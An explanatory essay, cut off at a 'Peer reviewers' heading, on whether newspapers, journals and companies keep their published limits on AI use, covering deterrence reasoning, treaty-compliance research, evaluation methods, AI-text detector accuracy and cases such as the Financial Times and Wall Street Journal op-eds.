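# Do organisations follow the limits they publish on their own use of AI?

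## What is a published restriction on AI use, and why might publishing it matter?

A published restriction on AI use is a public statement by an organisation that it will not use artificial intelligence (AI) in some way, or will use it only under stated conditions. For example, Stanford University's student newspaper, The Stanford Daily, bans the use of AI to draft or edit articles in its *Newsroom Policy on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, last updated in July 2026. Under the policy, a writer who puts AI-generated text into a draft without telling the editors has committed plagiarism. Every member of staff must sign the policy on joining, and work that violates it may not appear in the paper. Police forces, companies and the firms that build AI also publish limits. In each case, one can ask whether the organisation follows its stated limits and, separately, whether publishing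 them changes how it behaves.

The Daily still lets its reporters use AI as a search engine and to pull data out of documents. That makes the paper a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services, whoever built the system. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines the term similarly, as any person or body using an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A developer is a company that builds AI models, and it is also a deployer when it runs them itself.

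Compliance means conduct that matches the published restriction, whatever the reason. The effect of publication is the difference between what an organisation does and what it would have done had it published nothing. An organisation can comply fully even if publication has no effect. When States Newsroom, a group of American news sites, banned AI-generated stories in spring 2026, the opinion editor of its member site Kansas Reflector wrote in *Our pledge to the people of Kansas* (2026) that from one perspective the policy "simply codifies current practices". If that is right, the ban may be an example of selection, the tendency of organisations to publish limits they would have kept to anyway.

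### Kinds of restriction

Some restrictions are outright bans. The entertainment site A.V. Club states in its *AI Policy* that "AI authorship is strictly forbidden" for staff and contributors. Most newsrooms with AI policies explicitly rule out generative AI for writing and making images, according to *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026), a guide from the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). Other organisations allow the use but attach a condition, usually human review. Laura Zelenko, who heads editorial standards at Bloomberg News, told CJR that nothing there gets published without human oversight. A review requirement is harder to check from outside than a ban, because readers cannot see how closely an editor read the piece.

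A restriction may also be a duty to tell the public about AI use. OPB, Oregon's public broadcaster, promises to disclose AI use in anything its audience sees or uses, and to describe what staff used it for. Developers of the most capable models make another kind of promise, to hold back or stop if a model reaches a set level of danger. They publish this promise in a frontier safety framework, a plan for testing those models and for what the company will do at each danger level. One document often combines several kinds of restriction. The Stanford Daily's policy bans AI drafting, requires humans to verify all data analysis, and requires disclosure only to the editors.

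It also matters whom a restriction binds. OPB states that it does not use AI to reduce staffing or replace journalists, a promise that only its own management can break. A rule for staff binds employees or members, whom the organisation can train, supervise and dismiss. For example, New University, a student newspaper, has a "zero AI policy" under which a staff member caught using AI immediately loses their position. Organisations have less control over outside contributors. Maggie Harrison Dupré reported in *Futurism* that The New York Times had emailed freelancers to remind them that they must not submit anything that generative AI has produced, modified or enhanced. Organisations have even less control over customers, whom AI developers bind through acceptable-use policies. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) describes these policies as legally binding rules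 on what users may do with a model, backed by penalties such as a cap on queries or a closed account.

If an author breaks an academic journal's ban on submitting AI-written text, the journal has not used AI itself, but has either failed to catch the author or ignored the breach. The breach is therefore evidence about how the journal enforces its rules, and little evidence about whether it limits its own use of AI. The same problem applies to newspapers' opinion pages. *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports a Nieman Lab survey response from the Denver Post's editorial pages editor. She said the paper screens letters and columns with a detection program, but she is certain it has still unknowingly published AI-written material.

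The difference between staff and guests may show up in measured AI use. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran articles through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. At The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, it flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces, many of them by prominent guests, against 0.7% of news articles. Guests may write under looser rules, so the gap alone doesn't show that staff restrain themselves well or that the papers police guests poorly. The Journal's editorial page editor, Paul Gigot, defended an op-ed that the financier Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI, so a flagged guest piece there does not necessarily break the paper's rules.

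### How publication could change conduct

Most directly, publishing a restriction gives outsiders something to check an organisation's conduct against. When Russell and colleagues looked for AI policies at 100 outlets that had run articles flagged as AI-generated, they found none at 91 of them and an outright prohibition at two, the New York Post and the Michigan Daily. Readers of the 91 may dislike the AI use that the detector flagged, but they cannot say it broke a published policy. Checking for a breach can take little effort. Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* describes running a month of guest submissions to three publications through the same detector, which labelled 10 of 310 as at least 80% AI. Some restrictions are harder for outsiders to check, however. The Stanford Daily also forbids writers to upload a source's off-the-record information to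 a chatbot, and no reader could tell from the printed article whether a writer had done so.

Breaking a published restriction can also damage an organisation's reputation. A newspaper that runs a chatbot's prose may annoy its readers, but if it had promised not to, it has also deceived them. The Stanford Daily's *Letter from the Editors* (2026) argues that a newsroom that passes off AI sentences as its own damages its relationship with readers in the same way that a student who hands in an AI-written paper violates an instructor's trust.

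Staff can cite a published restriction when a manager asks for something it rules out. The magazine *Current Affairs* wrote its limits into its union contract (Werdmuller 2026, *Current Affairs says it's banning AI*). Its journalists can use AI for tasks such as research, but the text and pictures they publish must be their own. Staff also object without such a text. At the newspaper chain McClatchy, according to Kansas Reflector, reporters asked the company to take their bylines off story versions that an AI tool had produced. A written limit would presumably have strengthened their case. But reporters can cite an internal rule just as well as a public one. Anika Collier Navaroli, a policy specialist at Columbia, distinguishes in CJR's guide between the policy an organisation puts on its website and the more detailed internal rules it keeps for employees.

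A false public statement about an organisation's own practices may also be unlawful, so the organisation could face a penalty as well as embarrassment.

### A simple condition for keeping a restriction

The economist Gary Becker supplied a way to put these routes together. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. Carried over to published restrictions, with money standing in for utility, this gives a rule of thumb. An organisation keeps a restriction if

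p × L > g

where p is the chance that a breach comes out, L is the loss to the organisation if it does, and g is the gain from breaching. Outsiders who check and staff who complain raise p. Reputation and legal exposure raise L.

Suppose a company requires human review of its AI system's decisions and would save $2 million by quietly dropping the review. If the rule is unpublished, a breach has a 5% chance of becoming public, which would cost the company $10 million. Publishing the rule raises the chance to 10% and the loss to $15 million. An outside audit raises the chance further, to 40%.

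| Situation | p | L | p × L | g | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished | 5% | 10 million | 0.5 million | 2 million | Company breaches |
| Published | 10% | 15 million | 1.5 million | 2 million | Company breaches |
| Published, with outside audit | 40% | 15 million | 6 million | 2 million | Company complies |

In this example, publication alone triples the expected loss but does not change the company's decision. It would do so only if the gain from breaking the rule were between 0.5 and 1.5 million. With a smaller gain, the company would follow the rule even if it were unpublished, and with a larger one, it would break the rule even if it were published. The audit is a form of outside verification, a check of compliance by someone the organisation does not control, and it has a larger effect than publication here. At a 40% chance of exposure, even the lower loss of 10 million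 gives an expected loss of 4 million, which is enough to deter the company without publication. In practice, publication and outside verification are hard to separate, because outsiders seldom audit a rule they have never seen.

All these numbers are made up, and the rise in L is the least certain. If the public doesn't care about broken promises about AI, L won't rise. In the formula, doubling p also has the same effect as doubling L. Becker reports, however, that people with judicial experience commonly believe a change in the probability of conviction affects offenders more than a change in the punishment, though he adds that no prominent theory explains why.

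People often follow or break a rule without weighing what they would gain from a breach against the odds of exposure. Some act out of habit. Tav Klitgaard, who runs the Danish news company Zetland, told CJR that its AI policy is "not at all important" and that he doubts anyone ever looks at it; he credits an ingrained editorial culture instead. Others act out of conviction. The editors of The Stanford Daily believe that AI deprives student journalists of the chance to learn by struggling, and people who think that see little gain in a breach, whatever the odds of exposure. Still others have never read the rule, so they can't weigh the consequences of breaking it. Reuters requires everyone to take refreshed AI training each year, partly to keep them up to date with its policies.

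Within an organisation, the person who gains from breaking a limit may also not be the one who bears the loss. At New University, a writer submitted scripts that the editors later confirmed were AI-generated, despite the paper's zero-AI rule. The writer gained g in saved effort, while the paper bore L in embarrassment. If an organisation that complies still has a probability q of being falsely accused, and a false accusation harms it as much as a true one, then compliance lowers its chance of being accused by only p − q, and the condition becomes (p − q) × L > g. Detectors that often make false accusations therefore weaken the incentive to comply, even when they catch many real breaches.

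An organisation can also weaken, replace or withdraw a restriction instead of keeping or breaching it. Some newsrooms say in advance that they may revise their rules. OpenNews, in a guide to writing public AI policies, cites The Narwhal, whose AI working group "will regularly evaluate and update" its standards. Such updates may be innocent, or even tighten the rules, but a reader who checks only the current version will never find a breach of the old one.

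### Three views of what publication does

Some people think that publishing a limit binds an organisation. They argue that promises affect behaviour even when nobody enforces them. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, found something similar in laboratory games, which she describes in *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009). Eight people each decided how many tokens to put into a shared resource. They would have earned far more by limiting the group's total to 36. Standard theory predicted a total of 64, and when the players couldn't talk, they put in even more. The experimenters then let them talk face to face. Theory predicted no change, because anyone could make a promise and break it, but in many rounds the players kept their promises, and joint earnings rose sharply. A policy on a website is quite different from these promises, because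 the players learned the group's total after every round and scolded the unknown defectors, whereas a newspaper's readers rarely get such prompt news of a breach.

The opposite view is that a published restriction is cheap talk, a term that Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, uses for communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. An organisation can post a policy at almost no cost whether or not it means to follow it, so readers learn little from the policy. This view rests on an assumption common in political theory, which Ostrom, Walker and Gardner set out in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, that people facing strong temptation cannot make credible commitments unless an external agent enforces them. But outsiders can verify some restrictions, so the label does not fit all of them. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, also reject both the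 claim that cheap talk is never credible and the claim that it generally leads to efficient results. In Farrell's own model, where firms decide whether to enter a market that has room for only one, talk achieves partial but never complete coordination once the firms' interests conflict even slightly.

Others hold that publication works only with checking and penalties, as in the last row of the table. Ostrom's experiments partly support them. Groups that could talk and then chose to adopt their own system of fines did best, reaching 90% of the optimal return after deducting the cost of the fines. Players who could fine one another but had not agreed on a system fined so much that they lost a large part of their gains. Weak enforcement may even do harm. Ostrom recounts a field experiment in Colombia in which villagers who depended on local forests played a similar game. Players in five villages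 could talk to one another, while in five others the experimenters limited time spent in the forest, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round and a penalty for anyone over the limit. The villagers under the rule took more from the forest than those who had only talked. Ostrom cites other studies in which outside regulation "crowded out" voluntary cooperation. A freelancer or a customer who receives a rule from above may well be in the same position as the villagers under the imposed limit, though a newspaper that writes its own policy is not.

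## How can the effect of publishing a restriction be told apart from mere compliance?

Suppose 40 newspapers publish a ban on AI-written articles, and 38 of them have never run any. A year later, those 38 still run none and the other two still run them. Compliance is 95%, but publishing the ban has had no effect. Now suppose 40 other newspapers publish the same ban when only 10 of them run no AI-written articles, and a year later that number has risen to 20. Compliance is 50%, but ten newspapers have stopped running such articles. If none of the ten would have stopped without publishing the ban, then publishing it changed what ten newspapers do.

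That last condition is hard to check because nobody can observe what the ten would have done had they published nothing. A researcher has to estimate it, and counting breaches doesn't help. Legal scholars face the same problem with treaties. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, argues that high compliance may even be a sign that a rule has little effect. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly the number of whales the industry wanted to catch, and countries appeared to comply almost perfectly. Compliance can also be accidental. When the economies of the former Soviet states collapsed, pollution fell with output, and those states met many environmental treaties without doing anything to implement them.

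### Do treaties constrain states or screen them?

Treaties resemble published restrictions in that the parties choose what to promise, and often nobody punishes a breach. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states generally tend to keep their agreements. They concede that no one can verify this statistically, since it is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But they think that breaches often have causes other than a calculated decision to cheat, and that scholars who concentrate on sanctions overlook better ways to improve compliance.

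In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accept that compliance is high, but argue that most treaties ask states for little more than they would have done anyway. They imagine a school board member attending concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75%. The orchestras in both districts make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, a newspaper can publish a limit that is easy to keep by banning AI from its investigations, where it would never have allowed it, and not mentioning weather reports.

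Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as the difference between what it requires and what states would have done without it. Several well-known treaties were shallow by this measure. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying gases came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. The interim agreement from the first US–Soviet arms talks froze land-based missile launchers at the numbers each side already had or was building. Deeper treaties give states more reason to cheat. In the paper's model, two countries each start with a 100% tariff. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. If the model is roughly right, keeping easy promises is weak evidence that anyone will keep demanding ones.

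Downs and colleagues concede that some later arms treaties, such as the one that eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe, achieved deeper cooperation without provisions for enforcement. They doubt that these treaties were as deep as they look, because the Soviet system that would serve as the baseline no longer existed. They also describe the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s as both the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. This means that ranking treaties by their number of breaches would place it below a treaty that required no change in behaviour.

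Research on the International Monetary Fund (IMF) provided a more direct test. Countries that sign Article VIII of the IMF's treaty promise not to restrict payments abroad for current transactions such as imports. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely than non-signatories to impose such restrictions, after controlling for economic conditions. Von Stein pointed out in reply, in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), that the IMF usually urged countries to sign once they had lifted their restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they signed.

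To deal with this, von Stein used a statistical model in which unmeasured traits, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, can affect both the decision to sign and later conduct. In this model, signing lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and hardly at all after that. On this account, the treaty mainly screens out governments that would not comply, because the effort of qualifying puts them off, and those that sign would have complied anyway.

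Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A government that signs in good faith may still be tempted to renege in a crisis, and its promise may stop it. They also count compliance before signature as an effect of the treaty, since a government that plans to sign has reason to find out first whether it can manage without restrictions. This argument has some force, but von Stein had already noted that restrictions became more common again after the year of signature, which would be surprising if governments were protecting their reputations.

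The two sides also disagree about the statistics. According to Simmons and Hopkins, most of the gap between the two estimates comes from how each handled the time since a country's last restriction, and little of it from selection. They then matched countries that signed with countries that did not, based on past restrictions and signs of political will such as openness to foreign capital. Signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 24 percentage points in the year after signature, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 43. That range is wide, and matching does not rule out unmeasured differences between the paired countries, so a government's private resolve could still explain part of the result.

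A change of government helps separate the effect of a commitment from the resolve of the leaders who signed it, because their successors may not share that resolve. *When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (Grieco, Gelpi and Warren, 2009) found that shifts from right to left weakened the effect of the IMF's Article VIII but did not remove it. If signing only reflected what one government wanted, the effect should have disappeared when that government left. Researchers could run the same test on an AI restriction when a newspaper gets a new editor or a company gets a new chief executive.

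The answer may also depend on what was promised. In *Guest Post by Yon Lupu*, Lupu describes estimating how likely each state was to join a given treaty from its history of joining treaties, and then comparing conduct. The UN convention on discrimination against women appears to have improved women's rights significantly, while the convention against torture had no significant effect on violent abuses. So selection can explain much of the good conduct of those who promise, but not necessarily all of it.

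### Comparisons that can show an effect

Comparing an organisation's conduct before and after it publishes a restriction is the simplest method, but it can mislead because AI use also changes for other reasons. He and Bu (2025) found in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* that the share of AI-written text in scientific papers rose from 2023 onward at journals with and without AI policies. At a journal that published its policy in 2023, a before-and-after comparison would make the policy appear to have encouraged AI use.

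A scandal can cause the opposite error, which is to credit a restriction with too much effect. If a newspaper prints quotations that a chatbot invented, the editor might publish a ban on AI use, dismiss the writer and start checking every quotation, all in the same week. AI use may then fall even if the ban contributed nothing. A company that is sued over its AI system may also publish a restriction because its lawyers advise it to, when the lawsuit alone would have made it stop the restricted use.

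Comparing organisations that publish a restriction with those that don't over the same period controls for changes that affect everyone, but it reintroduces selection bias. Newspapers whose editors dislike AI are presumably both more likely to publish a ban and less likely to use AI.

Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons. It takes the change among publishers and subtracts the change among non-publishers:

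effect = (publishers after − publishers before) − (non-publishers after − non-publishers before)

In this invented example, the percentages are the shares of newspapers that run AI-written articles.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published a ban | 30% | 20% | −10 points |
| Published nothing | 40% | 34% | −6 points |

AI use fell by 10 points among organisations that published a ban, but it also fell by 6 points among those that didn't, so difference-in-differences gives an estimated effect of 4 points. Comparing the two groups only after publication would give an estimate of 14 points, but publishers' AI use was already 10 points lower before they published.

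This estimate is right only if AI use at the publishers would also have fallen by 6 points without a ban, an assumption called parallel trends. A scandal that affected only the publishers would violate this assumption. The method also assumes that nobody changes their behaviour in anticipation of the ban. If reporters stop using AI while their editors are still drafting it, the "before" figure is already low and the estimate leaves out part of the effect.

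Above all, the researcher has to know when each organisation published. A policy page may carry no date, or only the date of its latest update. He and Bu collected the policies of 5,114 journals in January 2025 and again in October, but they did not have the release dates. In January, they could identify no policy at 1,529 journals. By October, nearly 800 more journals required authors to disclose AI use, and most of these came from that group. A journal in the "no policy" group may therefore have had a policy for part of the period, while a policy in the other group may have been only weeks old. Both errors make the groups look more alike, so the similar growth in AI text is weak evidence that the policies had no effect. Archived copies of web pages could narrow the dates.

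Differences in when organisations publish can help if the dates are reliable. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) applies the method to software developers who began using AI in different months. It compares each developer's output before and after they began, and subtracts the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. But standard calculations can go wrong when effects grow over time or differ between early and late adopters. For example, a newspaper that published a ban in January may serve as the comparison for one that published a ban in June. If the effect of the January ban is still growing, the calculation wrongly subtracts that growth from the estimated effect of the June ban.

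Researchers can also look for something that shifts the publication date for reasons unrelated to the outcome. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) uses the date of each firm's first scheduled contract review with GitHub after GitHub launched Copilot, its AI programming assistant, because these reviews prompted firms to adopt Copilot. For AI restrictions, a routine review of an organisation's ethics code might work, provided that the review affects AI use only by leading to publication. That condition would fail if the review also introduced new staff training.

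Random assignment deals with selection. As von Stein explains, if sick people choose to take a drug and healthy people choose not to, comparing their health afterwards doesn't show whether the drug works, so medical researchers decide by chance who gets it. No one can force a randomly chosen newspaper to publish a ban, but a press association could recruit newspapers willing to adopt one and draw lots for which of them publish it this year and which wait. To separate the effect of publication from that of the rule, both groups would have to adopt the rule internally at the same time, with only one group publishing it.

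In this design, editors who know that researchers are watching may be unusually careful, and the result would apply only to newspapers willing to take part. With 40 newspapers in each group, the study would also usually miss an effect as small as ten percentage points.

### What outsiders can see

Each of these comparisons requires some measure of AI use, and outsiders rarely have a good one. Detection programs make mistakes, and He and Bu's method cannot distinguish authors who used AI to polish their grammar, which most journals allow, from those who used it to write the argument. Other uses leave no text to test. For example, a company that uses AI to sort job applications may leave no public trace of it.

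AI use is much easier to measure from inside an organisation. *When Less Is More* (2026) tracked employees' queries to an AI system month by month as their employer cut its usage target from 200 queries to 100 at one set of branches after another. This was a target, not a limit. The same kind of records would also show whether staff obeyed a limit, but organisations seldom share them with outsiders.

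The alternative is to rely on what organisations and their staff report, and they may have reasons to lie. Raustiala notes that the Soviet Union systematically falsified its whale catches to appear in compliance, so even the near-perfect record on whaling was partly false. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter has required creators to disclose AI use since 29 August 2023, which gives researchers an exact date for the rule's start. But *How to Disclose?* (2026), a study of that rule, has to assume that creators disclose truthfully. Kickstarter may suspend those who do not, but the study found that projects with an AI disclosure did significantly worse at raising money, which gives creators a good reason not to disclose. Non-disclosure is common in newspapers too. When Russell and colleagues checked 200 articles that their detector had flagged, 96.5% of the authors had disclosed nothing.

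Scoring companies on public documents can also miss promises that they keep without writing about them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, gave a company a point for each part of its commitments that its own publications showed it had met. If ten companies all keep a promise but only five document it, the average score is 50%. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the companies had mostly not promised to publish such evidence, and some may stay silent for security reasons. The method can also score companies too high. Because it leaves out press reports and leaks, a company that breaks its promise in secret can still earn the point. Some companies also earned points for marking AI-made audio and images although they had no models that produce either.

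### Questions to put to a study

A reader can judge most studies of AI restrictions by asking whom the restriction binds, what the researchers observed, what they compared it with, and who did the checking. In He and Bu's study, the restriction binds authors, whom the journals do not employ. The researchers estimated the share of AI-written text, mostly in abstracts, and compared journals with a policy to journals without one, many of which soon adopted one. Academics at Peking University did the checking from published papers, so the result does not depend on authors' honesty. The study is therefore good evidence that AI writing spread at both kinds of journal, but poor evidence that authors broke a limit on AI writing, because 96.8% of the journals that required disclosure allowed authors to use AI for writing and editing.

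## Do newspapers, journals and conferences follow the AI rules they publish?

AI rules are easier to test in publishing than in most fields because researchers can run the finished text through a detector. They have done this for newspapers, academic journals and the peer reviews of a large conference. Newspapers' rules apply to their staff and, often less clearly, to guest writers. Journals' rules apply to authors, and the conference's rules apply to reviewers.

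### Newspapers

Russell and colleagues collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers put online between June and September 2025. They used an AI detector, Pangram, which labelled about 5% of the articles AI-generated and another 4% a mix of human and AI writing. The two groups total 17,059 articles, or about 9%. That share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones.

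The 9% doesn't measure how often newspapers break their AI rules, because it includes newspapers that have no such rules. Russell and colleagues have since expanded their check of AI policies from 100 flagged articles to 200, each from a different newspaper. Of these newspapers, 186 had no public policy, 12 allowed AI and 2 banned it. The two with bans are still the New York Post and the Michigan Daily, a student paper whose editors can fire staff for producing content with generative AI.

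Both newspapers with a ban had therefore run an article that the detector flagged, but the sample can't show how often bans fail because it includes only newspapers with flagged articles. If 50 newspapers banned AI and 48 of them never published any AI text, a researcher who started from flagged articles could find only the other two, and every ban in the sample would appear to have failed. Finding bans at only 2 of 200 newspapers with flagged articles would not show that bans work either, because bans may be just as rare among newspapers with no flagged articles. Nobody appears to have measured the compliance rate, which would require starting from a list of newspapers with bans and counting how many ran AI text.

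Starting from flagged articles is less of a problem when testing a duty to disclose, because the duty arises only once a newspaper has used AI. One policy that Russell and colleagues quote requires journalists to tell readers about AI use in anything approved for publication. Only 7 of the 200 articles contained a disclosure by the author. Even if all seven came from the 12 newspapers that allow AI, at least five of those newspapers ran a flagged article without one. If all 12 require disclosure and the detector was right, those five broke their own rule. That is a high rate, but it is based on only 12 articles.

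Some of the 186 newspapers with no public policy may have had an internal one, and outsiders cannot tell whether an article breaks an unpublished rule. For *Policies in Parallel*, Becker, Simon and Crum (2023) asked 207 news organisations in twelve countries for their AI guidelines and analysed 52 sets. They found 33 of these online and got the other 19 from the organisations or from other sources. Ten more organisations had guidelines but refused to share them.

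### How far can detectors be trusted?

A detector can miss AI text or flag text that a human wrote. The second error, a false positive, matters more here because it wrongly counts a writer as having broken the rules. Pangram's maker reports a false-positive rate of 0.001% on news. Bradley Emi and Max Spero, who co-wrote the paper, also wrote the technical report on the detector, so other estimates are useful. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested Pangram separately and found a rate of 0.08%. Russell and colleagues ran it on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used a chatbot to write one, and it flagged five (0.10%).

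The table shows how many false positives to expect at each rate if humans had written all 186,507 articles. The last column scales that number to the 200 flagged articles that Russell and colleagues checked by hand. The 1% rate is a deliberately pessimistic assumption.

| False-positive rate | Basis | Expected among 186,507 articles | Expected among the 200 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | Pangram's maker | 2 | 0.02 |
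| 0.08% | Jabarian and Imas | 149 | 2 |
| 0.10% | Opinion pieces from before December 2022 | 187 | 2 |
| 1% | Assumption | 1,865 | 22 |

Even with a false positive rate of 1%, only about a ninth of the 17,059 flagged articles would be false positives, so the finding that AI text is common in American newspapers is fairly reliable.

Accusations against a particular newspaper are much less reliable. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about two of the 200 articles would be false positives, the same number as came from newspapers with a ban. False positives should make up a larger share of flagged articles at those newspapers, because if a ban works at all, there is less real AI text to find. The average newspaper in the study contributed 122 articles, so at the same rate about one in nine newspapers that never used AI would have at least one flagged article. The New York Post and the Michigan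 Daily may well have published AI text, but one flagged article each is weak evidence of it.

A detector also can't show which rule, if any, a writer has broken. In one article, Pangram flagged a quotation from a source who had probably used AI to write it. The reporter had done nothing wrong. When Russell and colleagues compared Pangram with a rival detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 articles, the labels matched for 98.4% of the articles Pangram had labelled human but only 78.4% of those it had labelled AI. They attribute most of the disagreement to how each program treats mixed text. The rules are also most often unclear for mixed text, since many newsrooms that forbid AI drafting allow a grammar check.

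### What newspapers do when a breach comes out

In August 2026, the Financial Times ran a column on American tariffs by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann. Readers complained in the comments that it was obviously AI, according to Mediaite's *Financial Times Slaps Disclaimer on Harvard Professor's Anti-Trump Article*. The paper then added a note at the top acknowledging that AI had condensed a longer draft and that its editorial code prohibits AI in the writing process. The code is slightly looser than the note suggests. It forbids AI-written article text as a "default position" but allows exceptions if editors approve them, according to *AI in journalism*, a running list of such cases for the trade publication Press Gazette (Tobitt, 2026). Nobody seems to have approved this one. The paper enforced its rule to the extent that it publicly admitted the breach, but only after readers had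 noticed it.

Less than two weeks later, The Wall Street Journal faced a similar complaint about an op-ed by Stanley Druckenmiller and reacted differently. Druckenmiller told NOTUS that "of course" he had used AI, but denied that it had written the whole piece (*Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller's WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*). Paul Gigot, who runs the opinion pages, stood by the op-ed, saying the argument was Druckenmiller's own. In a column quoted in *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026), Gigot later told readers that his own staff follow a stricter rule: "No letting AI draft a column or editorial."

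The Journal had published no AI guidelines for contributors, so Gigot was not waiving one when he declined to hold a guest to the rule for staff. But the Journal's public page on AI promises transparency "in all instances", and the op-ed carried no disclosure, so a strict reader could still consider that a breach. *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* (LoGiurato, 2026) reports that some newsroom staff and their union worried about the precedent.

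Other newspapers have taken stronger action. Tobitt reports that the Danish paper Berlingske suspended a journalist over an article with invented quotations, and that The New York Times stopped working with a freelancer whose AI tool had copied parts of a Guardian book review. The Sydney Morning Herald took down an academic's opinion piece. The Australian site Crikey removed four articles by a contributor who said she had used ChatGPT to proofread, suggest subheadings and improve some phrases. Its editor admitted that nobody had sent the contributor the guidelines beforehand, so she may have broken a ban she didn't know about.

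Outsiders often noticed the breaches first. A reader wrote to The New York Times about the book review, and an AI professor complained about Crikey on LinkedIn. This suggests these newspapers are willing to enforce their rules but do little to look for breaches. However, a list of scandals is a poor guide to how often newspapers enforce their rules, because it omits breaches that nobody noticed and articles that editors quietly turned down.

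The Washington Post asks guest writers to confirm that they have not created or manipulated their submission with AI. Semafor checked opinion pages and found 17 guest articles in the Post that Pangram labelled partly or wholly AI. A spokesperson pointed to the policy but did not comment on the articles. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Pangram would have to check about 17,000 human-written articles to wrongly flag 17, more than the 15,977 opinion pieces Russell and colleagues collected from the Post over three years. Unless Pangram does much worse on opinion writing than its record suggests, some guests gave a false confirmation and the paper did not catch them.

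### Journals

Academic journals publish AI rules much more often than newspapers do, and nearly all of the journals' rules permit AI use. Of the 5,114 journals that He and Bu classified in January 2025, 3,556 allowed authors to use AI if they declared it, two allowed it without a declaration, and 27 banned it. He and Bu found no policy for the rest.

Most policies permit AI, so the growth in AI text at journals with a policy isn't evidence of breaches. It isn't evidence that bans fail either, because He and Bu had too few journals with bans to study separately and grouped them with journals that require disclosure.

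Their method couldn't identify individual breaches in any case. It estimates how much AI text a large group of papers contains, based on how often certain words appear:

observed frequency = (1 − α) × frequency in human text + α × frequency in AI text

where α is the share of AI text in the group. For example, suppose an adjective appears once per 1,000 words in human abstracts and 11 times in AI abstracts. If it appears three times per 1,000 words in a journal's recent abstracts, α is 20%. He and Bu did this for all the adjectives at once, in 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025, and chose the α that best fitted the data. Two other methods based on word counts gave very similar trends. The result holds for the group as a whole, and nobody can work back from it to a particular author.

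Failing to disclose AI use is a breach, at least where the journal required disclosure. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, about 0.1%, disclosed AI help with the writing. Only 0.01% of papers did so in early 2023, and the share had reached 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025. But they estimate that even in that quarter, about 40 papers showed signs of AI for every one that disclosed it. The version of their study published in the journal PNAS in February 2026 has the same main figures.

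The true breach rate is probably lower than 40 to 1 implies. Some of the papers appeared in journals with no disclosure rule. Others may have been submitted before the journal had one, since papers take months to appear and He and Bu didn't know when the policies came out. Some journals collect the declaration in a cover letter or an online form, where readers never see it. He and Bu may also have missed some disclosures, because they report only those in the methods and acknowledgements sections, and many journals want a separate statement just before the references. *Lexical Diffusion* found AI disclosures in 28 of 633 articles (4.4%) from a single ophthalmology journal between January 2024 and May 2026. That is over 40 times the share that He and Bu found, though the period is later and one journal may not be typical.

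Even so, most authors who used AI probably didn't declare it. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale found that editors at ten cancer journals rejected manuscripts with AI text substantially more often before peer review. The AI text may not have been the cause, as weaker manuscripts may also be more likely to contain it, but authors who hear of this will probably be reluctant to declare their AI use. He and Bu suggest that authors may be unsure what needs declaring, or may fear for their reputations, and call this a "cautious approach". Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, rejected that description when Bradford interviewed him for *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*. "I would describe it as a lie," he said. Glynn also blames the journals for leaving their rules vague, for example by exempting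 "light editing" without defining it.

It is unclear whether the policies made authors more likely to disclose. Two-thirds of the 76 papers with a disclosure came from journals with an AI policy, but about 70% of the journals had one. If those journals also published about 70% of the papers, authors were no more likely to disclose under a policy than without one. He and Bu are more hopeful, and read the rising trend in disclosure as a sign that policies may be persuading some authors to declare. The trend could also reflect a general change in authors' habits, and 76 papers are too few to decide between the two explanations.

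### Peer reviewers

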